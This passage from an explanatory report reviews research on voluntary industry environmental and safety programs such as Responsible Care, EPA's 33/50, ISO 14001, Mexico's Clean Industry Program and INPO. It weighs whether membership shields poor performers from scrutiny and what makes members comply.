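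With Chris Koerber, they repeated the study using grades from 2001 to 2005. Members no longer scored worse than non-members overall, but they didn't score better either, and they showed no advantage in pollution, wildlife protection or the management of expansion. They did score higher on conserving natural resources, such as water and energy. Saving these also saves money, so this is where a company would be most likely to act without anyone checking.

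The grades are a weaker measure of environmental performance than pounds of pollution. Campaigners awarded them and gave a lot of weight to whether a ski area was expanding into undeveloped land, so a resort could run its lifts on wind power and still get a poor grade for building new trails. The results are therefore better evidence that membership was a poor guide to a ski area's record than that the program made any ski area's record worse.

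### ISO 14001 and the limits of an audit

ISO 14001 differs from these programs because an outside auditor must approve a member before it can use the name. The International Organization for Standardization, an independent standards body, published it in 1996. Auditors check the management system, not emissions, as in the later version of Responsible Care. A plant that fails an audit can lose its certificate.

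In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 American plants that counted as major sources of air pollution and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than the others. Their companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certified plants also complied better with the law. In both studies, the researchers tried to correct for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to seek certification.

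King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak, also writing in 2005, did not find that certification was associated with lower emissions. They saw certification mainly as a way for companies to reassure customers who could not easily inspect them, such as those in distant countries. A certificate can do this by showing that a management system exists, even if the system changes little.

The two results may be compatible. A plant can have a management system for years before paying an auditor to certify it. If the system reduces pollution, much of the reduction may come before certification, and the difference between certified and uncertified plants will depend on how many uncertified plants already have a similar system.

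Certified plants also differ in how seriously they take the standard. Olivier Boiral interviewed people at nine certified organizations in Canada for a 2007 study and found that many treated the system as paperwork, which they brought up to date before an audit and otherwise neglected. Nine organizations are too few to show how common this is. But Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann surveyed certified plants for a 2011 study and also found large differences in how thoroughly they followed the standard. Plants that followed it closely had better environmental records.

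This makes the average effect of ISO 14001 hard to interpret. If half of certified plants cut their emissions by 10% and the other half do nothing, the average cut is 5%, which a study might or might not detect. Customers can't tell from the certificate which plants cut their emissions, although the audit was supposed to make that possible.

### An audit against a legal limit

In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, auditors check emissions too. A plant pays an independent auditor from a government list to measure its pollution and examine its equipment. If the plant meets the legal standards, or makes the changes needed to meet them, it gets a certificate and the government stops inspecting it for at least two years. The number of certified plants rose from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007.

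In a 2016 draft, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, Foster and Gutierrez studied the program using inspection records and satellite estimates of air quality. They found that certification had little effect on the plants that obtained it. They think this is because, within each industry, the plants that applied were the ones that could comply most cheaply. This is the opposite of adverse selection, and it makes sense because a dirty plant could not get the certificate without cleaning up.

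The program still seems to have reduced pollution. Once the cleanest plants had identified themselves, inspectors could concentrate on the rest. Suppose an agency can inspect 100 of an industry's 1,000 plants each year. If 400 plants become certified, the same 100 inspections cover one in six of the remaining plants instead of one in ten, so an uncertified plant that breaks the rules is more likely to be fined.

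Comparing members with non-members would miss this benefit, or even count it against the program, because the improvement happens among non-members. The evidence is indirect, since the satellite readings cover an area rather than a single smokestack. The argument also depends on certificates being accurate, because if dirty plants could get them, inspectors would focus on the wrong plants.

### Pooled results and corporate climate pledges

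In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of earlier studies and found that participants in voluntary environmental programs had not, overall, improved more than non-participants. The average is of limited use because the programs were so different and several of the studies relied on the same American data, but it does suggest that Responsible Care's disappointing results were not unusual. In their literature review, Zhang and Khanna report a similar result for a program in the metal-finishing industry, where participants made little additional reduction.

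The most common voluntary commitments today are probably corporate climate targets. Many companies set these on their own, without joining a program, so nobody else is responsible for following up. In a 2025 study, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped mentioning them. The media reported on only three of the companies that missed their targets.

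The remaining 60% reported meeting their targets, but this doesn't show that the targets caused the reductions. A company can choose a target it expects to reach anyway, and the pandemic lowered many companies' emissions in 2020. The study provides better evidence that a company could quietly drop its target with little consequence, much as a utility could leave Climate Challenge.

### What the programs have in common

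| Program | Who checked | Penalty for doing little | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the members themselves | Expulsion, in theory | No faster cuts in pollution, perhaps slower; possibly fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors, who checked management systems | Having to leave the association | No detectable change in emissions or accidents |
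| 33/50 | Nobody verified results, but the law required public reports | None | Disputed, probably a modest reduction |
| Climate Challenge | The Department of Energy reviewed members' own reports | None | No overall difference; early joiners cut more |
| Sustainable Slopes | The members themselves | None | Lower grades at first, later no overall difference |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors, who check management systems | Loss of the certificate | Mixed |
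| Clean Industry (Mexico) | Outside auditors, who check legal emission standards | No certificate | Little change at certified plants, but less pollution overall |

The most consistent pattern is that members' progress looks less impressive once researchers compare it with that of similar non-members. This holds for Responsible Care, 33/50 and Climate Challenge, which covered different industries and had different sponsors. In each case, emissions were already falling or companies had other reasons to cut them.

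Performance also varied widely among members of the same program. Some companies in the 33/50 program far exceeded their pledges while others made no progress, and some plants certified under ISO 14001 follow the standard while others maintain it only to pass audits. A program's average result can therefore be weak even if some members made a serious effort.

The finding that early joiners do more comes from two programs, and in both the early joiners were already under more pressure. Joining early also does not reliably identify the serious members, since the small plants that Zhang and Khanna believe were shirking had all joined 33/50 in its first year.

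The evidence that joining makes companies perform worse is weaker. It consists mainly of the disputed estimates for Responsible Care and the increase at small 33/50 plants, which disappeared in the larger sample. The low grades at ski areas could reflect which resorts chose to join.

Outside audits have not guaranteed better results, but most of these programs asked auditors to look at management systems. Only the Mexican program tied its certificate to measured emissions, and its benefit came from how government inspectors used the information. One draft study of one country is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that a voluntary program can help regulators find the worst polluters if those polluters can't join.

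## Does membership protect poor performers from scrutiny?

Most of the programs described so far let poor performers join. In the ten-firm example, outsiders eased their pressure on members, and a firm that would have complied on its own then stopped complying. Both steps need evidence, because outsiders might ignore membership, or might ease pressure without affecting how hard members try.

Scrutiny can come from the public, government inspectors, investors, courts, and legislators deciding whether an industry needs stricter laws. These groups know different things about a company and have different powers over it, so membership could protect a poor performer from some of them but not others.

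### Whether outsiders can tell members apart

King and Lenox's "smoke screen" argument is that companies following a common code look alike, so outsiders can't single out the worst. The code could have prolonged this confusion, but outsiders were already treating chemical companies alike before it existed. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives two examples. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover any operation involving chemicals, including those that posed no hazard to the public.

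The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) gave outsiders a way to compare plants, and membership offered no protection from this because members and non-members filed the same reports. PBS's *Trade Secrets*, an investigation of the industry's internal records, describes research finding that the companies whose share prices fell most after the reports came out spent the most on cleaning up, and that their emissions fell significantly in the following years. A Dow executive said that mandatory disclosure had done "more than all other legislation put together" to get companies to cut emissions voluntarily.

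A code could hide more about members' performance where no public record exists, for example on the state of a plant's safety equipment. In its original proposal for Responsible Care, the Chemical Manufacturers Association planned to build "a collective record of tangible improvement" from members' data and self-evaluations, which it said would increase its credibility with government and the public. A collective record can show that members are improving on average, but it doesn't identify the members that aren't improving.

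Outreach under the program did reassure some people. Barnett and King quote a city manager who toured an Exxon plant and no longer had the same fears about it, though he still expected accidents. He had learned about the plant's safety precautions and its monitoring of air and water, so he may have had good reason to worry less. The tour was a smoke screen only if a tour of a badly run plant would have reassured him just as much, and one anecdote can't show whether it would have.

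PBS reports that while the industry was promoting Responsible Care, large manufacturers sought guarantees that would let them keep many of their pollution and worker exposure problems secret. This conflicts with the program's promise of openness, and it suggests that these companies did not expect the program's reputation to be enough to protect them from scrutiny.

A program might also draw attention to the companies that stay out. King and Lenox suggested this as one reason why non-members' emissions began to fall faster after 1990. They did not measure how much attention either group received, so both this effect and the shielding of members from scrutiny are inferences from emissions.

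### Fewer inspections for members of 33/50

The best evidence that membership reduces scrutiny comes from the 33/50 program. EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement and declining would bring no special scrutiny. Innes and Sam tested this with records of state and federal inspections at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They also counted enforcement actions, which range from a notice of violation to a criminal charge.

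| Share of plants with at least one in an average year | 1989–1991 | 1992–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, members' plants | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspection, non-members' plants | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, members' plants | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action, non-members' plants | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Members' plants became slightly less likely to be inspected, while non-members' plants became more likely. Enforcement actions increased for both groups, but more for non-members.

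Innes and Sam then adjusted for other influences on inspectors, including the size of the company, the plant's earlier violations, its toxic releases the year before, and local air quality. They estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of an inspection by 26% and its chance of an enforcement action by 44%. In a model that counts repeat visits, membership reduced the number of inspections by 37%. These estimates already account for each plant's releases, so they leave out the effect of plants becoming cleaner, which would have reduced the number of inspections by about a further 6%.

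The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Before any adjustment, the average number of inspections per plant rose by the same small amount in both groups. Innes and Sam think this is because inspectors were concentrating on large companies in those years, and members were much larger. The estimated reduction in enforcement was statistically significant in 1992 and 1995 but not in 1993 or 1994. Innes and Sam also could not estimate a version of the model that gave each plant its own baseline, so unmeasured differences between the plants might explain part of the result.

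Innes and Sam interpret the reduction in inspections as an unofficial reward that companies anticipated. In their sample, 42% of the companies that joined had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of those that did not. Much of this gap reflects size, since large companies have more plants for inspectors to visit. Among companies similar in size and other traits, those with a recent enforcement action were still about 12 percentage points more likely to join. But a company in trouble with regulators might also have joined to repair its reputation, without expecting fewer inspections.

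The reward could be worth a fair amount to a company. Suppose a plant has a 10% chance each year of an enforcement action that would cost it $1 million in legal fees, repairs and penalties. Cutting that chance by 44%, to 5.6%, would save the company an average of $44,000 a year. A company that did not intend to keep its pledge could join for almost nothing.

The study does not show whether inspectors gave this reward to members that deserved it. Innes and Sam had the data to separate members by how much they cut their emissions, but they reported a single average effect for all of them. Members varied widely, and nearly a quarter of the companies whose pledges EPA could measure made no progress while in the program. Whether membership protected poor performers depends on whether inspectors reduced their visits to those companies too.

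### When fewer inspections make sense

An agency that can inspect only a fraction of plants each year should spend less time on the cleanest ones. Economists have long argued that regulators can get companies to behave well despite low fines by concentrating on those with bad records, which gives companies a reason to avoid a bad record. Lighter inspection for members could be part of such a strategy, and the increase in inspections at non-members' plants is consistent with it.

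Some programs have openly offered lighter regulatory oversight in exchange for membership. EPA's Performance Track program gave members less frequent reporting requirements, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water discharge permits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Voluntary Protection Programs take approved workplaces off the agency's list for routine inspections.

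When an agency openly offers members benefits such as fewer inspections, everyone can see what members receive and ask whether they have earned it. The offer also gives companies with poor records more reason to apply, so the agency has to screen applicants well and remove members whose performance slips. Mexico's program screened applicants by requiring plants to meet measured limits before it stopped inspecting them. The 33/50 program accepted any eligible company that filed a plan, so membership alone gave inspectors little reason to inspect other companies instead.

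### What happened to share prices after an accident

Barnett and King used share prices to test whether Responsible Care changed how an accident at one chemical company affected the others. Investors have a strong interest in judging a company correctly, and share prices reflect their judgment every day. The study covered 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, but left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

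For each accident, they looked at the shares of the other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all over the period. They used about a year of data from before the accident to work out how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market. They then compared the actual change in the share price over the next five days with the change this predicted. For example, if the market rose by 1% and a company's shares, which would normally have risen by the same amount, fell by 0.5%, the company had an abnormal loss of 1.5%.

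Companies that had an accident lost about 1% on average. Other companies in the same narrow line of business also lost money, and their losses changed over time.

| Period | Average loss at other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

For a company worth $1 billion, a 1.1% loss from an accident at another company's plant is $11 million. The result supports the idea of a reputational commons. It also suggests that Responsible Care helped the industry's reputation as its founders intended, although members did not cut their pollution faster than other companies.

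Many other things changed around 1990, including the publication of the TRI, so Barnett and King also compared accidents at members' plants with accidents elsewhere. Before the program, an accident at an association member's plant cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at another plant. Once the program was running, it cost them about 0.3 points less. This change is better evidence for the program than the table is, because a general recovery in the industry's image would have softened the effect of both kinds of accident. They also checked whether the memory of Bhopal was fading, and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster.

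The estimates for the early years are fragile because they rest on few accidents. About 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, which probably means about four accidents, and about 15 accidents fall between Bhopal and the start of the program. Each accident provides hundreds of share prices, but those prices are not independent of each other. If bad news about oil prices hit chemical companies in the same week as one of those accidents, most of their shares would have moved together.

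Evidence from the oil industry also raises doubts about how much investors punish accidents. *Penalties for industrial accidents*, a study of how the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster affected BP's reputation and stock returns, concludes that even an accident of that size may not cause significant declines in returns for oil and gas firms, and questions whether industries need programs to protect a shared reputation at all. But the study covers one disaster at one company in a different industry, so it does not overturn the results from the chemical industry.

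### Who benefited from calmer investors

Barnett and King expected that membership might also shield a company when another company had an accident, because investors would see members as safer. But members lost slightly more than non-members after other companies' accidents, though the difference was not significant. Investors apparently did not take membership as proof that a company was well run, which counts against the idea that membership alone misleads them.

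The program reduced the damage that a member's accident did to other companies in the industry. Barnett and King suggest that better communication explains this. Members had to tell their neighbors about the risks of their plants, and the association improved the center that gives emergency crews technical advice after a chemical accident. People who already understand a risk learn less from an accident and have less reason to blame the whole industry. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this explanation is an inference.

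The smaller losses may also reflect better judgment by investors rather than misplaced trust. Between Bhopal and 1990, investors may have treated every accident as a sign of a coming disaster or a harsh new law, and later learned that most were followed by neither. If members became safer, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's disputed estimates suggest, a weaker reaction would also have been justified.

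The change could still have helped poor performers indirectly. As long as one company's accident cost its rivals millions of dollars, they had a strong reason to press it to improve. A program that reduces that cost without making accidents less likely weakens the peer pressure it relies on. Neither Barnett and King nor the accident studies tested whether this happened.

In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls the program a success "from a financial perspective". But he had earlier found that it did not make its members perform better, so he worries that such programs may gain "undue credence" with regulators and others. The oil spill commission, for example, recommended this one as a model.

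### Whether membership helps in court

In a negligence case, the person harmed has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Courts often look at normal practice in the industry to decide what is reasonable. This is the basis for King and Lenox's argument that membership works as a kind of insurance.

The defense has limits because American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but do not have to accept it as sufficient. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them. A whole industry can be careless, and the code it writes might require no more than its members already do.

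A code can also weaken a member's legal position. Suppose explosions at two plants, one owned by a member and the other by a non-member, injure people nearby, and neither plant had rehearsed its emergency plan. The non-member can argue that no rule required a rehearsal. But the member had promised in writing to hold one every year, and its chief executive had signed a form reporting its progress. The injured people's lawyers can use both documents against the member.

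The industry's lawyers were aware of this risk, which had already led some Canadian companies to refuse to sign the first statement of principles. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's general counsel and an outside lawyer reviewed where Responsible Care might create liability. They told the board that the legal issues were "manageable" and should not stop the program from going ahead. This suggests they saw the program as a legal risk worth taking and not mainly as a defense.

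A company that ignores the code completely therefore gets little protection, at least if the other side can obtain its internal records. One that does the paperwork and little else has the most to gain, because it can show that it had a plan, a training course and a yearly review. Since the code requires few measurable results, the other side will find it harder to show that these were inadequate.

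Innes and Sam's data allow an indirect test of whether companies value this protection. Some states had strict liability for environmental harm, which makes a company pay for damage it causes however careful it was. Evidence of good practice is much less useful there, so if companies join programs as a legal defense, they should be more likely to join in states with negligence rules. The estimates for the 33/50 program point slightly in that direction but are far from statistically significant.

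That is only weak evidence against the insurance argument, because members of 33/50 pledged to reduce releases, and such a pledge would be less useful in court than a detailed safety code. A better test would compare the outcomes of similar lawsuits against members and non-members of Responsible Care. Without that comparison, it is plausible that membership offers legal protection, but how much is unknown.

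A successful defense would not necessarily be bad. If courts accept a code as evidence only when a company has followed it, they reward care and give other members a reason to comply. The law would then provide a penalty that the association lacked.

### How a program could prevent a law

A program can protect poor performers most completely by preventing a law that would have applied to them. Innes and Sam draw on a 2000 model of this by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett. In the model, an industry first decides how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The people harmed by the pollution then decide whether to pay the cost of organizing a campaign for a stricter law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much the industry has to cut.

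Suppose residents could spend $15 million on a campaign that would win a law requiring a total pollution cut of 40 units, each worth $1 million to them. If the industry has cut nothing, they gain 40 − 15 = $25 million by campaigning, so they campaign. If the industry has already cut 25 units, the law would add only 15 more, worth $15 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the residents have no reason to start it.

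The industry cuts 25 units instead of 40. Pollution is higher than it would have been under the law, but the residents are no worse off, because they also save the $15 million. The government saves the cost of writing and enforcing the law. Forestalling a law can therefore leave everyone at least as well off as before, provided the industry makes the cuts.

The industry has to do more when the threat of a campaign is stronger. If a large environmental group already has members and staff in the state, a campaign might cost only $5 million, and the industry would have to cut 35 units to prevent it. If a campaign would cost $40 million or more, the industry doesn't have to do anything, because the residents could never recover their costs.

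Innes and Sam tested whether companies respond to political pressure, using the number of Sierra Club members per person in each state to measure the strength of environmental groups. Companies in states with more members were more likely to join 33/50. They also released about 3% less of the program's chemicals for every 10% increase in Sierra Club membership, though this result is significant only at the looser 10% level. The findings suggest that companies respond to political pressure, as the model predicts, but they don't show that this response prevented any law.

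How much residents benefit depends on whether they know how much the industry has cut emissions. Suppose they believe a code has cut emissions by 25 units when the real figure is 5. They don't campaign, and they gain $5 million instead of the $25 million a campaign would have brought. A code with no emission levels makes this mistake more likely, although the TRI lets residents check at least the chemicals it covers.

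The example also treats the industry as one actor, which hides the effect on poor performers. If a few leading companies make the whole cut of 25 units, the others avoid the law without doing anything. They benefit more than the leaders do, because the leaders have already met much of what the law would have required. This protection doesn't depend on belonging to the program, since non-members also avoid the law.

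### What internal documents reveal about the motive

According to the summary in *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health*, Givel (2007) argues in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care* that Responsible Care's main goal has been to change public perception and oppose stricter public health and environmental laws.

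Other readings of the industry's documents support the claim about perception. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, found that the association test-marketed every aspect of the program before launching it to the public in 1990. The association emphasized a "commitment to improve performance" because polls and focus groups had shown this would be its strongest message. In April 1990 alone, it spent nearly $3 million on print advertising. From 1991, it committed $10 million a year for five years to public outreach, including $8.5 million a year for advertising.

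The documents also show that the association was already fighting laws by ordinary means. In June 1987, more than a year before the board approved Responsible Care, its directors were discussing a plan for companies to pledge money for campaigns against state toxics initiatives, according to PBS's *The Program*. At the September 1988 board meeting, the chairman listed preventing a clean air bill as one of two major achievements since June. The board approved Responsible Care the following day, so the program can't have helped prevent the bill.

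The program's influence on legislation is hard to isolate because an association that wants to prevent a law will lobby, advertise and point to its good works at the same time, and a bill that fails may have had many opponents. Although the documents are good evidence of what the association wanted, they are poor evidence of what the program achieved.

Later history suggests that any protection was limited. Congress passed a much stricter Clean Air Act in 1990, just as the association was promoting the program most heavily. By 2002, according to the association, regulations had come to cover most of what the program required. The program may still have delayed some laws or weakened others. Nobody can rule this out, because there is no way to observe what legislators would have passed without it.

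### Whether less scrutiny leads to less effort

Even where membership reduces scrutiny, it causes moral hazard only if members respond by trying less hard. Innes and Sam come closest to testing this, because they measured both inspections and releases. If inspections kept releases down, companies that had more inspections per plant in one year should have released less in the next. The estimates are in that direction, but they are small and not statistically significant.

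Inspections may still have an effect. Companies with serious pollution problems tend to attract more inspectors, which can hide the benefits of inspections. The 33/50 program also asked for cuts beyond what the law required, while inspectors check whether a plant is obeying the law, so a company could have become less compliant after inspectors stopped coming without changing its releases of the program's chemicals.

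The timing of the changes is also ambiguous. Between 70% and 85% of the reduction in releases that Innes and Sam attribute to the program came in 1992, but inspections of members did not fall until 1993. Regulators may have been rewarding members for cuts they had already made. Members' advantage over non-members did not grow significantly after 1992, so they may also have stopped making extra efforts once inspections fell. But their advantage did not shrink significantly either, so there is no sign that they went back to polluting more.

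Evidence that more scrutiny increases effort is somewhat stronger. The companies that lost most on the stock market after the TRI reports went on to cut their emissions, although some may have done so anyway because they had the most to cut. Innes and Sam estimate that strict liability reduced releases by 25% to 30%, though only one version of the result is significant, and only at the 10% level. If pressure from investors and courts makes companies clean up, they should clean up less when membership removes some of that pressure, and how much less depends on how much it removes.

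Evidence for moral hazard would have to show both that members face less scrutiny and that they perform worse, and the two best-studied programs each provide only half of it. In 33/50, members faced fewer inspections, but they probably cut their releases more than they would have without joining. In Responsible Care, members may have improved more slowly than other companies, but the emissions studies did not measure whether inspectors, neighbors or customers had gone easier on them. The small plants that Zhang and Khanna studied in 33/50 fit the theory most closely, because they appeared to pollute more after joining a program that brought lighter enforcement, but that result did not hold in the larger sample.

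## What has made members comply

Most industry-run programs put little pressure on members that did nothing. The best-known exception is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the owners of American nuclear plants inspect and grade one another.

### How INPO works

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards and obey strict federal ones, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities had a lot to lose. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, reports in the presentation *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97.

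The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described the system in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. At the time INPO had 26 member utilities, with 104 reactors at 66 sites, and a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant, watching people work and testing the operators on a simulator. Preparation and the report took another three or four weeks.

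INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. About 40% of the grades are 1s, 40–50% are 2s, and 10–15% are 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A plant with a 5 has to shut down, and INPO last gave that grade in the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

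The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Plant owners insure against damage and lost production through an industry mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer can look at the grades in INPO's office, though it can't take copies, and it charges less for sites with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and it might lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011.

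INPO can also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent the company letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. Prompted by INPO's concerns, the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case established INPO's reputation within the industry. It also suggests that inspections and peer pressure were not enough until the regulator closed the plant.

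Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first detailed account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, and considered its self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to industry leaders' sense that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Rees explains the change as communitarian regulation, an idea he later applied to Responsible Care. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", so the community partly resulted from the accident and INPO's work. INPO also spelled out the responsibilities of each job, which gave employees at different companies a common idea of good conduct. But INPO's members also faced grades, insurance premiums and the NRC, so their history can't show what shared norms would have achieved alone.

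### Safer plants, but no comparison group

American nuclear plants became safer after INPO's founding. The oil spill commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that "collective radiation accident rates", which probably refers to workers' radiation exposure, fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. Ellis lists the results without labels as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". The first two most likely mean that the share of maximum output plants could deliver rose from 63% to 92%, and that automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none.

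It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it and there are no non-members for comparison. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners had a financial reason to improve because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

Aviation became much safer under a different arrangement, in which a government agency oversees safety with help from engineers who work for the manufacturers. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold, so accidents per flight fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. A large improvement over several decades is therefore weak evidence for INPO's method.

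The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigor and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily judge these criticisms because the grades are secret. The oil spill commission nevertheless concluded that INPO appeared to have helped. Ellis, who has an interest in defending INPO, presents it as an effective model but calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

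Cases in which INPO found problems that the regulator had missed would be better evidence of its contribution. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion, Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that this has happened. A plant can meet every federal requirement while its performance is declining, and INPO, which grades plants against a higher standard, has at times noticed the decline first. INPO's president, Robert Willard, told the same panel that INPO now monitors plants continuously instead of every couple of years and shares more with the NRC than it used to. The two organizations jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

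The NRC is now cutting back some of its oversight, citing the industry's long record of good performance. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings in the wider overhaul and questioned whether the NRC has adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety. If utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC backs it, a weaker NRC could weaken INPO too.

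### Four trade associations compared

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied more ordinary industries. In 2003 they compared four trade associations' programs to see whether dirtier firms were more likely to join. Their sample included more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. The programs had quite different rules, which Nash describes as they stood in about 2000.

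| Program | Who took part | Outside checks | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | All members of the association | Optional, by industry managers and a few outsiders | Possible, but the association said it had expelled nobody |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | All members | Compulsory every three years, by an outside auditor | The association had ended at least 12 memberships |
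| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | All members | Optional | In use |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | About a third of members, by choice | None | None, only peer pressure |

Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one program, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox does not say which programs these were, but the one that attracted dirtier firms is almost certainly Responsible Care, for which he and King had already reported the same pattern. The one that attracted cleaner firms must then be the foresters' or the distributors', since only those two associations used expulsion.

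Lenox offers the link with expulsion as speculation. There are only four programs to compare, and they differ in many other ways. The cause could also run in the other direction, because an association whose members are mostly clean can expel the rest without losing much. The study also concerns who joined, so it can't show whether the threat of expulsion made anyone pollute less.

The distributors' association expelled companies for refusing to be checked, which is much easier to establish than poor performance. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after a 1998 vote to require on-site audits. A company that failed an audit had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second audit, which only three of the first 120 or so companies audited needed. A company with something to hide would rather leave than let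 an auditor in, so a rule like this can keep out poor performers even if the association never judges how clean a member is.

The chemical distributors' association could be strict about auditing its members because of their suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to audit the distributors they used, and each manufacturer did it differently. The number of audits frustrated many distributors, who wanted a single one that every supplier would accept. A distributor that left the association to avoid its audit would still have faced audits by its suppliers.

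Some manufacturers wanted more than a check of management systems, and 18 of them paid for an additional inspection of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. Inspectors looked at how a distributor's workers actually unloaded trucks, whereas the usual audit established whether the distributor had a written procedure for doing so.

Nash concludes that codes may be most effective when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. She and Howard found that all 16 chemical companies in their study had begun auditing their carriers, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. But what the companies did inside their own plants varied widely. Responsible Care may therefore have changed the conduct of its members' business partners more reliably than the members' own.

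### Conditions for compliance

A small membership makes cooperation easier and shirking easier to notice. INPO's president can fit every chief executive into one room, while the American chemical association had 191 members in 2000. But the distributors' association expelled some members even though it had well over 100. Small size also doesn't give companies a reason to cooperate. The nuclear industry was small before Three Mile Island, yet its companies largely kept to themselves.

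A shared fate can give companies a reason to comply, though it explains why they start a program better than why they follow it. Chemical companies had a shared fate after Bhopal, but members of Responsible Care still cut their pollution no faster than other companies. The nuclear industry's position was more extreme, because after repeated accidents the public and the government could refuse to let anyone operate reactors. A nuclear accident can also destroy the owner's own plant, so a utility gains from safety whatever the others do. The textile companies had no such common threat and joined their program to stand out from foreign competitors and to please customers such as Levi's and The Gap.

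Members' results have to be visible to someone who will act on them. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory, but the industry's association attached no penalty to high emissions. INPO keeps its grades secret from the public but shows them to the few people who can replace a plant's managers or lend it staff. The chemical association moved toward INPO's approach in June 2000, when its board decided to rank members on some aspects of the code and send the ranking to all of them.

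A program can fail badly if nobody outside a company sees its risks in time. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated how much a fall in house prices could hurt them.

The penalty for shirking has to cost a member more than complying would. In the ten-firm example, expulsion made a shirking member worse off by only 1, because it could still do business as before. A nuclear utility that left INPO would put its insurance at risk, and a distributor that failed its suppliers' audits could lose the products it sells. Neither penalty is a fine that the association has to collect.

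Both penalties also depend on someone outside the association. In the Tuck School of Business article, King draws on research on several industries to argue that effective programs get their power to penalize members from non-governmental organizations or the threat of regulation. Gunningham argued that the government had to make sure the chemical industry's association did its job honestly, put pressure on members the association could not move, and regulate the companies that stayed out. He thought the government should regulate directly where the industry's interest was too far from the public's.

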